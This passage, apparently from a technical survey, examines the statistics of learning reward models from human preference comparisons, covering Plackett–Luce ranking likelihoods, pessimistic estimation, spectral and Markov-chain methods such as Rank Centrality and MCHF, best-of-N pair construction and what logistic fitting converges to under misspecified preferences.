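Splitting a ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did, treats the pairs as independent, but they are correlated because an annotator who overrates a response favours it in every pair. The alternative is to maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices, each made from the responses that remain.

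Zhu and colleagues prove error bounds for both estimates. The bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor that grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof, since the full likelihood has lower variance in large samples. The variances can be calculated exactly when all responses are equally good. The table shows how many independent comparisons one ranking is equivalent to.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Value when split into pairs | Value with the full likelihood |
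|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes about 6% of the information in a ranking of four items and 12% in a ranking of nine. The larger problem is that standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.8 when software counts a ranking of nine as 36 separate comparisons.

### Why a policy needs a pessimistic estimate

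The bound on eᵀSe applies to pairs like those in the data, but a policy looks for the response with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in the data. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 poorly tested responses whose true scores are all 0 and whose estimated scores have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5, so the policy will choose that response over a well-tested one with a true score of 1. The same effect helped the two NASCAR drivers who ranked first and second after a single race.

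More comparisons don't necessarily help, because they may keep covering the same responses. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward averages at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy, however many comparisons there are. They relate this failure to a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward rose and then fell as a policy was optimised against a learned reward model.

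Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, works as follows:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by logistic regression.
2. Keep every set of weights whose distance from θ̂ is within the error bound, so that the set probably contains the true weights.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these weights would give it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If u is the average feature list of a policy's responses minus a fixed reference list v, the lowest value in step 3 is

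uᵀθ̂ − f × √(uᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹u),

where f is the error bound, I is the identity matrix and a small λ > 0 makes the inverse exist. The square root is large when the data contain few differences in the direction of u. If one response leads the reference by 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1 and another leads by 1.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0, subtracting twice the uncertainty leaves 0.8 and −0.5, so the first is the better choice.

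The reference matters because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no evidence about the first weight. Without a reference, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks. If the second response is the reference, the penalty stays below f. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data as the reference.

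The chosen policy's shortfall is at most a constant times the error bound multiplied by the same square root, evaluated for the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy's responses well. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when coverage is limited.

Neural networks make step 3 impractical. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is a substitute, because it keeps the policy near text that the data cover. The substitute is imperfect because the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not uncertainty about the reward. It therefore protects the policy only to the extent that annotators compared responses like those the starting policy writes.

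### Guarantees for neural networks

A weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple to match people's preferences. Sun and colleagues keep the features fixed but let the reward be any sufficiently smooth function of them, which a multilayer neural network learns. They also assume that training comes close to the best fit the network can achieve. The error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by a truncated Kullback–Leibler divergence, then shrinks roughly as

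N^(−a/(a + d)) × log² N,

where a grows with the smoothness of the true reward.

With a = 4 and four features, the first factor is 1/√N. With 4,096 features, it is N to the power −0.001, and halving it would take about 10³⁰⁸ times as many comparisons. For a million comparisons, the formula gives about 190 with its unknown constant left out, while a model that assigns each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred has an error of at most 0.69 on the same scale. The theorem shows that the method works given enough comparisons, but it can't explain why reward models work with the amount of data they have.

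An error in a win probability p becomes an error in the score difference that is about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 for an even match and 101 when one side wins 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that compared responses should be fairly close in quality.

They also question whether training has to use score differences, since choosing the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly. Their alternative trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won from that response alone, and uses the predicted log-odds as the score. This estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, so it shares the Borda count's weakness when some responses meet stronger opponents than others.

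Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow all the weights of a network to change. They replace the feature difference z with the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and build the matrix S from these differences. An earlier bound for nonlinear rewards by Zhu and colleagues levelled off at a positive constant as the number of comparisons grew. The new bound on the error in the weights goes to zero as 1/√N. It holds if some setting of the network reproduces the true reward exactly, the reward changes smoothly with the weights, and the smallest eigenvalue of S is positive.

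The last condition rules out language models, because the theorem gives no bound when the smallest eigenvalue of S is zero. Each comparison adds one direction to S, so a network with seven billion weights and a million comparisons leaves at least 6.999 billion directions with an eigenvalue of zero. More data would not fully solve this, because in many networks, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it changes no output, so no comparison can provide evidence about that direction. Guoxi Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running robot, with a reward network of only 84 weights. Its last layer had no constant term, which would have cancelled from every difference.

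These obstacles concern the weights, but a reward model can be accurate even if its weights are not unique, because many settings of the weights can produce the same scores. Only the scores affect the policy, so a bound on predicted score differences is more relevant to RLHF than a bound on the weights.

In 2026, Luo and colleagues introduced a model that, as Fang and colleagues describe it, scores an item in a comparison by adding the item's own free score to a nonlinear function of its features in that comparison. The function can be a neural network, and setting all the free scores to zero gives the usual reward model. This approach suits rankings of language models, where each model appears in thousands of comparisons and features such as answer length vary between them. It is less useful when a response appears in only one comparison, because its free score could fit that single result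 without using the features. The shared function then helps only if the free scores are removed or strongly penalised.

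## Markov-chain methods for features and language models, 2020 to 2026

Rank Centrality estimates a separate strength for each item, so it can't score a response that nobody has compared. Researchers can use a spectral method to train a function that scores text, either by estimating item scores and then fitting the function to them, or by alternating between the two steps. A 2026 proposal instead uses a Markov chain to define the policy.

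### Scores first, features second

The simpler route is to estimate a score for each item with any item-scoring method, then fit a function of the items' features to those scores, for instance by least squares.

Suppose the three responses in the running example have values of 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature, such as clarity. Their logistic scores are 0.43, 0.14 and −0.57, so the least-squares slope is (0.43 + 0.57)/2 = 0.50. Rank Centrality's strengths give a slope of 0.48. Logistic regression on the feature differences, which estimates the slope directly from the thirty results, gives 0.49 with a standard error of 0.28. The three methods give nearly the same slope when every item has many comparisons.

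Weighting the scores matters more when some items have far fewer comparisons than others. In a well-connected graph of equally strong items, a score based on 16 comparisons has about 12 times the variance of one based on 200, but ordinary least squares gives both the same weight. The analyst can correct this by minimising eᵀΛe, where e is the vector of differences between the estimated and predicted scores and Λ is the graph Laplacian. In large samples with nearly equal strengths, this weighting restores the precision of the direct fit.

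No choice of weights helps when the scores are badly biased. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, where the response with a worked example won 60 of the 100 comparisons, logistic regression gave that feature a weight of 0.41. In the two-stage route, each winner's lead depends on the ridge penalty and is 0.67 when λ = 1, so the average lead of the responses with examples is (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.67 = 0.13. The average lead rises to 0.43 with λ = 0.1 and 0.78 with λ = 0.01. The estimate therefore depends on the penalty the analyst chooses, and adding more prompts with the same win rate would not change it.

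Repeated judgements of the same pair help. The table shows the average lead that Rank Centrality would estimate if the true win rate were 60% and the analyst added half an artificial win to each side of every pair.

| Judgements per pair | Average estimated lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.41 |
| True value | 0.41 |

The bias arises because two-stage estimation converts each pair's few results into a score before averaging, while the direct fit combines the results of all prompts first. Two-stage estimation is therefore reasonable for ranking language models, which each appear in thousands of comparisons, but not for typical reward-model data.

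### Alternating between a chain and a regression

Yildiz, Dy and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Ranking Regression*, avoid the problems of the two-stage route by letting the scores and the function correct each other. The general approach takes its name from a later journal article, *Spectral Ranking Regression* (Yildiz, Dy and colleagues, 2022). It keeps a separate score s_i for each item but requires that, by the end of training, every score equal the function's prediction. For a linear function of the features x_i, the problem is to

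maximise ℓ(s) subject to s_i = x_iᵀβ for every item i,

where ℓ is the usual log-likelihood and β is the list of feature weights. An intercept sets the zero of the scale.

The algorithm is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for splitting a constrained problem into easier parts. Besides s and β, it keeps a correction u_i for each item. With a quadratic penalty of strength ρ, one round has three steps:

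1. Update the scores. Hold β and u fixed and choose the s that maximises ℓ(s) − (ρ/2) Σ (s_i − t_i)², where t_i = x_iᵀβ + u_i is the item's current target.
2. Update the function. Hold s and u fixed and regress s_i − u_i on the features by least squares to get new weights β.
3. Update the correction. Add x_iᵀβ − s_i, the remaining gap between the prediction and the score, to u_i.

Only the first step uses the comparison results, and only the other two use the features. Without the correction, a fixed penalty would leave the scores partway between the function's predictions and the values that fit the results best. As gaps accumulate in u, they shift the targets until the scores and the predictions agree.

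The Markov chain appears in the first step. Setting the slope of the penalised likelihood to zero gives

observed wins − expected wins = ρ(s_i − t_i)

for each item. This is the ridge equation with the target t_i in place of zero. In the derivation by Maystre and Grossglauser, the left side is the flow into item i minus the flow out of it, for a chain that moves from j to i at the rate k_ij/(w_i + w_j). Without the penalty the two flows are equal. With it, an item whose score is above its target receives more than it sends out, and an item below its target sends out more than it receives. Adding moves from the first kind of item to the second restores the balance, so the updated strengths are again a stationary distribution. As in iterated Luce Spectral Ranking, the algorithm finds this distribution by repeatedly updating the rates.

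For the three responses with feature values 1, 0 and −1, a starting slope of 0 and a penalty of ρ = 5 give:

| Round | Scores of A, B and C | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24, 0.08, −0.32 | 0.284 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.05, −0.43 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 0.44, 0.03, −0.47 | 0.454 |
| 10 | 0.49, 0.00, −0.49 | 0.494 |

The first round is an ordinary ridge fit, which pulls the scores towards zero. Later rounds pull them towards the line instead. B's score goes to zero because B's feature value is zero, even though B won 11 of its 20 comparisons.

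The final slope must match the one from direct logistic regression. Once the scores match the predictions, the gap s_i − t_i equals −u_i, so observed minus expected wins equals −ρu_i. The least-squares step makes u uncorrelated with every feature, so each feature's observed total over the winners equals its expected total, which is the condition that defines the logistic fit. For a linear function, the chain is therefore another way to compute the logistic fit, with the same statistical accuracy and the same weaknesses, including infinite weights when the features can order every training pair correctly.

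### Reported speed and accuracy

Since the linear version doesn't change the estimate, its main possible advantage is speed. Yildiz and colleagues report that their two algorithms learned the weights up to 579 times faster than Newton's method. But Newton's method is a strong baseline only when there are few unknowns, and developers of neural reward models use gradient methods instead.

*Deep Spectral Ranking* (Yildiz, Dy and colleagues, 2021) is a more relevant comparison. It replaces the linear function with a deep neural network and uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it suits this problem because strengths that sum to one form a distribution over the items. *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) describes the earlier paper's proof that the score update under this penalty is still the stationary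 distribution of a Markov chain.

The baseline was a siamese network, which scores every item with the same weights and compares the scores. A reward model trained with the standard logistic loss also has this structure. On five real ranking data sets, the spectral algorithms were up to 175 times faster than the siamese network. They also predicted rankings better, improving top-1 accuracy (how often a model identifies the highest-ranked item) by up to 26% and Kendall's tau (how well two orderings agree) by up to 6%.

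The gain in accuracy is surprising, since the constrained problem maximises the same likelihood. The two training procedures may stop at different solutions, of which a neural network has many. The result would then be evidence that the constrained procedure is a better way to optimise the network, though this might depend on the network's size, the stopping rule and the tuning of the siamese baseline. It would not show that stationary distributions contain information absent from the likelihood.

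*Deep Spectral Ranking* attributes the speed advantage to long rankings. A siamese network has to process many combinations of items, and Yildiz and colleagues note that one pass through the data takes exponentially longer as the rankings lengthen. The alternating scheme handles the rankings in the score update, where each item is represented by a single number, so the network needs only one target per item.

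*Spectral Survival Analysis* applies the scheme to models that predict how soon an event, such as a patient's death, will happen. The scheme carries over because the standard likelihood treats each death as a choice of one patient from all those still at risk. These choice sets can be very large, which again favours separating the scores from the network.

### One judgement per response

Such savings are much smaller on typical reward-model data. If every response appears in a single comparison, a million comparisons involve two million responses. Direct training runs the network on all of them in each pass, and so does the alternating scheme, which has two million targets to fit. Splitting a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs creates 72 inputs, so there is more to save, but ordinary software can also compute each response's score once and reuse it in every pair.

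The chain has little to do in the score update either. With the quadratic penalty, a pair that appears in no other comparison can be solved by itself. If its winner's target is ahead of the loser's by t, the new lead Δ satisfies

Δ = t + (2/ρ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

When ρ is large, the update therefore adds about (2/ρ)(1 − σ(t)) to the lead. The factor 1 − σ(t) also appears in the gradient of the standard reward-model loss. With ρ = 10, the update raises a target lead of 0 by 0.095 and a target lead of 2 by 0.023. The network then trains on these slightly shifted leads, so for isolated pairs and large ρ, the method indirectly follows the logistic gradient.

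Unlike the two-stage route, the alternating scheme can learn from isolated pairs. In the example with 100 prompts, the correction terms keep changing until the feature's weight reaches 0.41, and the penalty affects only how fast this happens. The scheme must store s and u for every response, which requires more memory and bookkeeping when the data contain millions of responses.

The 2021 tests compare training methods on data sets of rankings, so they don't establish which method would produce the better reward model for a language model. A direct test would train the same language model on the same pairwise preferences, once with the logistic loss and once with a spectral scheme, and measure how well each trained model predicts new human choices. It would also have to give both methods equal computation, because a method that converges faster can look more accurate if both stop early.

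### A Markov chain that writes responses

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, present a method called Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF). The states of its chain are all the responses that a language model might write to a prompt, and the chain's stationary distribution is the new policy rather than a set of estimated scores for a list of items.

The method starts from a function U(y, z), which is large when people prefer response z to response y, and from the probability μ(z) that the original model writes z. From y, the chain moves to z with probability

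P(y → z) = μ(z) exp(U(y, z)) / Z(y),

where Z(y) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each step therefore draws a response from the original model's repertoire, but favours responses that people prefer to the current one. The chain cannot move to a response that the original model would never write.

U still has to be estimated, and Koriyama and Liang describe a standard way to do it. A neural network takes both responses as input, and training maximises the logistic likelihood of the recorded choices, with U(y, z) replacing the difference between two scores. With this method, logistic fitting comes before the Markov chain.

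When a single reward function r explains all preferences, U(y, z) = r(z) − r(y). The factor exp(−r(y)) then appears in both the numerator and Z(y) and cancels, which leaves

P(y → z) = μ(z) exp(r(z)) / Σ_v μ(v) exp(r(v)).

The right side does not depend on y, so the chain reaches its stationary distribution in one step. That distribution is also the policy that maximises average reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the usual objective in RLHF. MCHF and reward-based training therefore have the same solution when preferences are additive.

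In the formula, exp(r(z)) is the BTL strength of z, so the policy's probabilities are proportional to strength multiplied by μ. The stationary distribution is therefore not an estimate of the strengths themselves. The three responses A, B and C have fitted strengths of 0.471, 0.355 and 0.174. If the original model writes all three equally often, the policy's probabilities equal these strengths. If it writes C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, even though the preferences are the same.

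### Preferences that no reward can represent

MCHF and reward-based training differ when preferences are not additive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Koriyama and Liang measure the departure by finding the sum g(y) + f(z) that best approximates U and taking the largest remaining error, here written δ. If δ is zero, a reward function suffices. When U(y, z) = −U(z, y), the size of δ is between T/3 and T, where T is the largest absolute value of

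U(x, y) + U(y, z) + U(z, x)

over any three responses.

If U is the logarithm of the observed odds in the three-response example, then T is the log of the ratio between the implied and observed odds of A over C, log(9.33/1.5) = 1.83, and δ is 0.61, the lower end of the permitted range. When all three responses are equally likely under the original model, the stationary distribution is 0.481 for A, 0.313 for B and 0.206 for C, compared with 0.487, 0.327 and 0.186 from Rank Centrality. Both chains give C more weight than logistic fitting does.

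δ also limits how long the chain takes to settle. Koriyama and Liang prove that each step multiplies the distance between the current and stationary distributions by at most

min(1 − e^(−2δ), δ).

Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of responses. The limit is 0.61 in the example, and the actual long-run factor is about 0.30. The guarantee is much weaker for strongly cyclic preferences. With δ = 2 the limit is 0.98, so halving the distance could take 38 steps. The chain's speed depends on the cyclic part of the preferences, since even very large differences in quality do not slow it if they are additive.

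The established alternative for cyclic preferences is Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024. It seeks a policy that does as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Koriyama and Liang show that when δ is small, MCHF and NLHF make the same first-order correction to the reward-based policy. The first step of either algorithm approximately matches RLHF with each response's reward set to its average preference over the original model's responses. The second step adds the main effect of the cycles, and further steps change little, so two may be enough if each step takes a lot of computation.

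A numerical check of the result used 20 abstract outputs, a uniform original distribution, and preferences determined by random scores and random pairwise terms. MCHF and NLHF nearly coincided, and the first-order formula accurately described how they differed from the reward-based policy. The test used no text from a language model and no preferences estimated from limited data, so it supports the mathematics but does not show how the method works in practice.

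Koriyama and Liang see a practical advantage in the conditional step, because a user could keep asking for an improvement on the current response. They illustrate it with three annotators who each have a consistent ranking but whose majority preferences form a cycle:

| Annotator | Worst to best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

NLHF chooses all three responses equally often, so the first annotator needs three draws on average to see response 3. If preferences were infinitely strong, the chain would always move to the response that the majority prefers to the current one, and the average would fall to two. With the example's U values of 1/6 and −1/6, the ordinary MCHF step reduces the average only from 3 to about 2.97. Multiplying U by 10 reduces it to about 2.2. Koriyama and Liang also give conditions under which a finite multiplier reduces the average number of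 draws for more general preferences.

To use the chain with a language model, a developer would need a way to sample from P(y → z). The exact probabilities depend on Z(y), a sum over every response the model could write, so the developer would have to approximate it or train a second model to write an improved response given the current one. Koriyama and Liang point out that the developer has to build this sampler only once and can then reuse it at each step. The NLHF algorithms that reliably converge have to sample from a mixture of the original and current policies at every step, which is also difficult.

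## Tests on real preference data, 2023 to 2026

Even a reward model that scores text from features depends on which pairs annotators see. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested how the choice of pairs changes the fitted model and worked out what logistic fitting converges to when no set of scores matches people's preferences.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts, instead of only responses to the same prompt as is conventional, reduces labelling errors. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between their true scores and β measures the annotator's skill. If the scores of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/β, the annotator labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly. Doubling the variance of the scores raises this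 to 72.5%, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 84.3%. Mixing prompts increases the variance because the average score differs between prompts. If these averages vary as much as the scores of responses to a single prompt, mixing doubles the variance.

Sun and colleagues generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data sets with six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3-8B and a fine-tuned version of each). They used an existing reward model, called the golden reward model, to label which response was preferred, and added random errors to the labels. For each setting they trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between responses to two randomly chosen prompts. They then used each trained model to select the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and used the golden model to measure how much better the selected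 responses were than ordinary ones.

Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts on both data sets. To find out why, the researchers had the golden model score ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial data sets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. On the middle-ranked pairs, training within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and mixing prompts helped greatly. The advantage mostly disappeared on the best-worst pairs, although mixing did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary data collection often lacks diversity.

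The best gap in quality between two responses depends on what is being estimated, so these results need not conflict with the same paper's theoretical advice to compare responses of similar quality. An even match gives the most information about the difference between two fixed items. But when the aim is to estimate the weight of a feature, a larger difference in that feature also adds information. In a model with one feature, widening the gap makes a comparison more informative until the better response leads by about 2.4, where it wins about 92% of the time, and less informative after that.

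The experiment's main weakness is that its annotator was a golden model, so the benefit for human annotators is untested. The model scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a recipe with a legal explanation as easily as two recipes. People may not have such a scale, in which case they could make more errors when comparing responses to different prompts.

The same study compared logistic fitting with simpler classifiers that predict from one response whether it won. Logistic fitting did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers lost less accuracy as errors increased, and they did better overall at the error rates the study described as realistic.

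### Measuring how well the pairs cover the test

The spectral gap measures how well comparisons connect a list of items. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea to any family of reward functions. Take two functions f and g from the family, and let Δf and Δg be the score differences that they give to a pair of responses. The connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

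(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test responses),

where the variance is calculated within each prompt and then averaged. A low value means that two reward functions can nearly agree on every training pair and still disagree widely on the test responses, so the data cannot tell which is right.

When each item has its own score, the connectivity degree is a rescaled version of the Laplacian's spectral gap, λ₂. It equals nλ₂/N for N comparisons among n items that count equally in the test. With three items, ten comparisons of each pair give a value of 3, while 29 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C give 0.15. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

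The measure matters for accuracy because a fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference, called the margin. For any threshold k, the share of correctly ordered test pairs is therefore at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

Pukdee and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a term that shrinks with more comparisons, divided by the connectivity degree. Larger margins also tighten the bound.

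The tests used four public data sets. For each, a linear reward head was trained on 10,000 preference pairs, using the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four models were tested on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following data set. The correct answers came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The connectivity figures use a variant of the measure suited to fixed test pairs, and all results are averages over five runs.

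| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Results were better with SHP than with the two data sets that emphasise safety, even though SHP had the smallest margin. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. Results were best with UltraFeedback, which had lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin.

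Four data sets are too few to separate these two explanations from others. UltraFeedback also shares its subject matter with the test, which would probably improve accuracy even if margin and connectivity had no effect. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet training on it gave no better accuracy. The margins cannot be read as preference probabilities. A lead of 10 corresponds to a win rate above 99.99% under the BTL model, but the fitted models misordered 18% to 26% of the test pairs.

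Pukdee and colleagues obtained clearer evidence from simulations with a known reward function, using 16 items and a small neural network. They varied how often the rejected response was strong or weak. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, because the measure describes the worst pair of reward functions and the true one may be easier to learn. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

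Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had earlier found a similar association in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They trained agents in small grid worlds where a misleading feature usually accompanied the real goal. Their method sorts some of the recorded attempts into a ranked chain and derives extra preferences from the order. On one task it produced a graph of 405 attempts and 791 edges, compared with 538 attempts and 594 edges for random pairs. The agents also reached the real goal more often on most tasks. But the method also selects informative attempts, which may account for some of the improvement, and the researchers say they had no mature results connecting graph structure to performance.

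### Pairs chosen by best-of-N sampling

Developers often build preference data with best-of-N sampling. They generate M responses to a prompt and pair the best with a rejected one, which may be the worst response or one chosen at random from the rest. M replaces the usual N, which already denotes the number of comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what logistic fitting learns from pairs built this way.

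The simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the same language model. Let F be a response's quantile, the share of the model's responses that are no better. When no single response has much probability, the fitted score is approximately

(M − 1) log F + a constant.

The scores preserve the true order, but the gaps between them grow with M, the number of candidates. A response at the 90th percentile leads the median response by 0.59 with two candidates, 1.76 with four and 8.8 with 16, although people's preferences are the same in each case. The gaps depend on how the developer selected the pairs, so they do not measure how strongly people prefer one response to another.

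In practice, the rejected response comes from the same set of candidates, so with a perfect judge the better response always wins. Logistic fitting can then keep lowering its loss by widening every margin, as it does for a list item that never loses. If the family of reward functions is bounded, the solution approaches that of the simpler case as M grows.

More candidates also concentrate the comparisons on fewer pairs. The table shows this for five equally common responses, when the rejected response is either a separate random draw or the worst of a separate set of M candidates.

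| Candidates, M | Random rejection: share of pairs with the best response | Worst rejection: share of pairs between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 15% |
| 4 | 69% | 36% |
| 16 | 98% | 94% |

The comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response when the rejected response is picked at random. If the worst response is rejected instead, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses, which provides no evidence about the responses in between.

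Unlike a single edge, a star has nonzero connectivity. For five items, a star with evenly divided comparisons has half the connectivity of comparing every pair equally. The upper bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for random rejection also contains a term that does not shrink as M grows. The star is still a poor design here because the best response almost never loses, so the data contain little evidence about how the others compare. The connectivity degree does not measure this loss of information.

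In simulations, increasing the number of candidates, M, improved accuracy when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, two candidates did at least as well as any larger number, and with 131,072 comparisons they beat eight candidates by up to ten percentage points.

The test on language-model responses confirmed only part of this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered UltraFeedback prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2 judged the responses. More candidates again helped when comparisons were few, and 2,048 pairs with 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with two. But using fewer candidates never became more accurate than using many, however many pairs the researchers used. They suggest that connectivity may matter less for these test pairs, which were not spread evenly over all possible responses.

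Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large number of candidates, M, when human labels are scarce. This advice holds if a person can pick the best of many candidates at a glance, as with images. They also state that a tournament finds the best of M candidates with at most log₂ M pairwise comparisons, but it takes M − 1 comparisons over log₂ M rounds. Choosing the best of 16 for 2,048 prompts would therefore take 30,720 pairwise judgements, almost four times the 8,192 needed for the two-candidate data set. The developer would also discard most of those judgements, which could have served as training data.

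The mix of candidates also matters, because the margin between two responses grows faster with M when more of the language model's output falls between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring candidates improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. This is consistent with the principle, since mediocre responses lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing middling candidates helped. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model's middling answers were already as good as the preferred test answers. This is plausible, but it relies on a fact about the scores that does not follow from the general principle.

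### Leaderboards have few items and many votes

Chatbot Arena's scores for language models have very little random error, because the average model had more than 26,000 comparisons by 2024. If two models are about equally good and the votes are well spread, the standard deviation of their score difference is about 0.018, or less than half a percentage point of win probability.

Fang and colleagues describe the standard BTL model as the baseline for ranking language models, with extensions for richer outcomes and for features of the comparison. Its usual estimator is logistic fitting. Rank Centrality would also be practical with this much data, and the choice between them would depend less on variance than on what each method estimates when the BTL model is wrong. In the three-response example, the two methods' estimates of A's lead over B differ by 0.11. On a leaderboard, that difference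 would be about six times the standard deviation due to random error.

### The closest BTL model depends on the sampling

If the frequencies in the three-response example (70% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for A over C) were the true probabilities, BTL scores could not fit all three, even with enough data to remove the random error.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that logistic fitting then finds the BTL model that minimises

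Σ (share of comparisons given to the pair) × KL(true probability, fitted probability).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a pair with true probability p and fitted probability q is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p and q are equal. If the BTL model holds, the fit can make the divergence zero for every pair, and how often people compare each pair makes no difference. Otherwise, the fit is closest to the true probabilities of the pairs that people compare most often.

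The equations for expected and observed wins show how the error is divided. If m is the number of comparisons of a pair and q its fitted probability, then

m_AB(0.7 − q_AB) = m_BC(0.8 − q_BC) = m_AC(q_AC − 0.6).

If people compare one pair twice as often as another, its fitting error is half as large. Suppose they compare A with B half as often as each of the other two pairs. The fitted probabilities are then 0.5 for A against B and 0.7 for each of the other pairs, so A and B tie even though people prefer A in 70% of direct comparisons. If people compare A with B even less often, B ranks first.

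The table shows the strengths of A, B and C that each method would give with unlimited data. Luce Spectral Ranking is the chain that uses the number of wins instead of the share of wins.

| Comparisons A–B : B–C : A–C | Logistic fitting | Rank Centrality | Luce Spectral Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 | 0.487, 0.327, 0.186 | 0.487, 0.327, 0.186 |
| 10 : 10 : 1 | 0.613, 0.299, 0.088 | 0.487, 0.327, 0.186 | 0.614, 0.290, 0.096 |
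| 1 : 2 : 2 | 0.412, 0.412, 0.176 | 0.487, 0.327, 0.186 | 0.439, 0.381, 0.180 |
| 1 : 10 : 10 | 0.290, 0.543, 0.167 | 0.487, 0.327, 0.186 | 0.314, 0.522, 0.164 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 0.231, 0.615, 0.154 | 0.231, 0.615, 0.154 | 0.231, 0.615, 0.154 |

To give every pair equal influence in logistic fitting, an analyst can divide each comparison's weight by the number of times that pair was compared. This makes every row except the last the same as the first. It also increases the random error, because rarely compared pairs then count as much as common ones.

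Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem in a simulation. They generated preferences from a BTL model, then altered them so that no scores fitted exactly but the closest BTL model stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error of the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original preferences and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the original preferences but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with the altered ones. With the altered preferences, the scores therefore approached those of the closest BTL model, as the theorem predicted, but the probabilities for individual pairs were still inaccurate.

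The BTL model holds exactly if, for each prompt, one process generates the chosen response and another independently generates the rejected one. A response's score is then the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two processes. If the first process produces a response 6% of the time and the second produces it 2% of the time, the score is log 3, or 1.10. Developers can meet this condition by generating chosen responses with a strong language model and rejected ones with a weak model, although the scores then reflect the difference between the two models and not necessarily anyone's judgement. Editing the rejected response to produce the chosen one breaks the condition, so the BTL model may not fit.

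### What the Markov chain converges to

Rank Centrality has a different limit because it uses only the share of comparisons that each side wins. With unlimited data, these shares approach the true probabilities however often people compare each pair. If p_ij is the true probability that i beats j, the limiting strengths satisfy

Σ_j w_j p_ij = w_i Σ_j p_ji,

with sums over the opponents of i. The comparison counts do not appear, which is why the Rank Centrality column stays the same until a pair disappears altogether.

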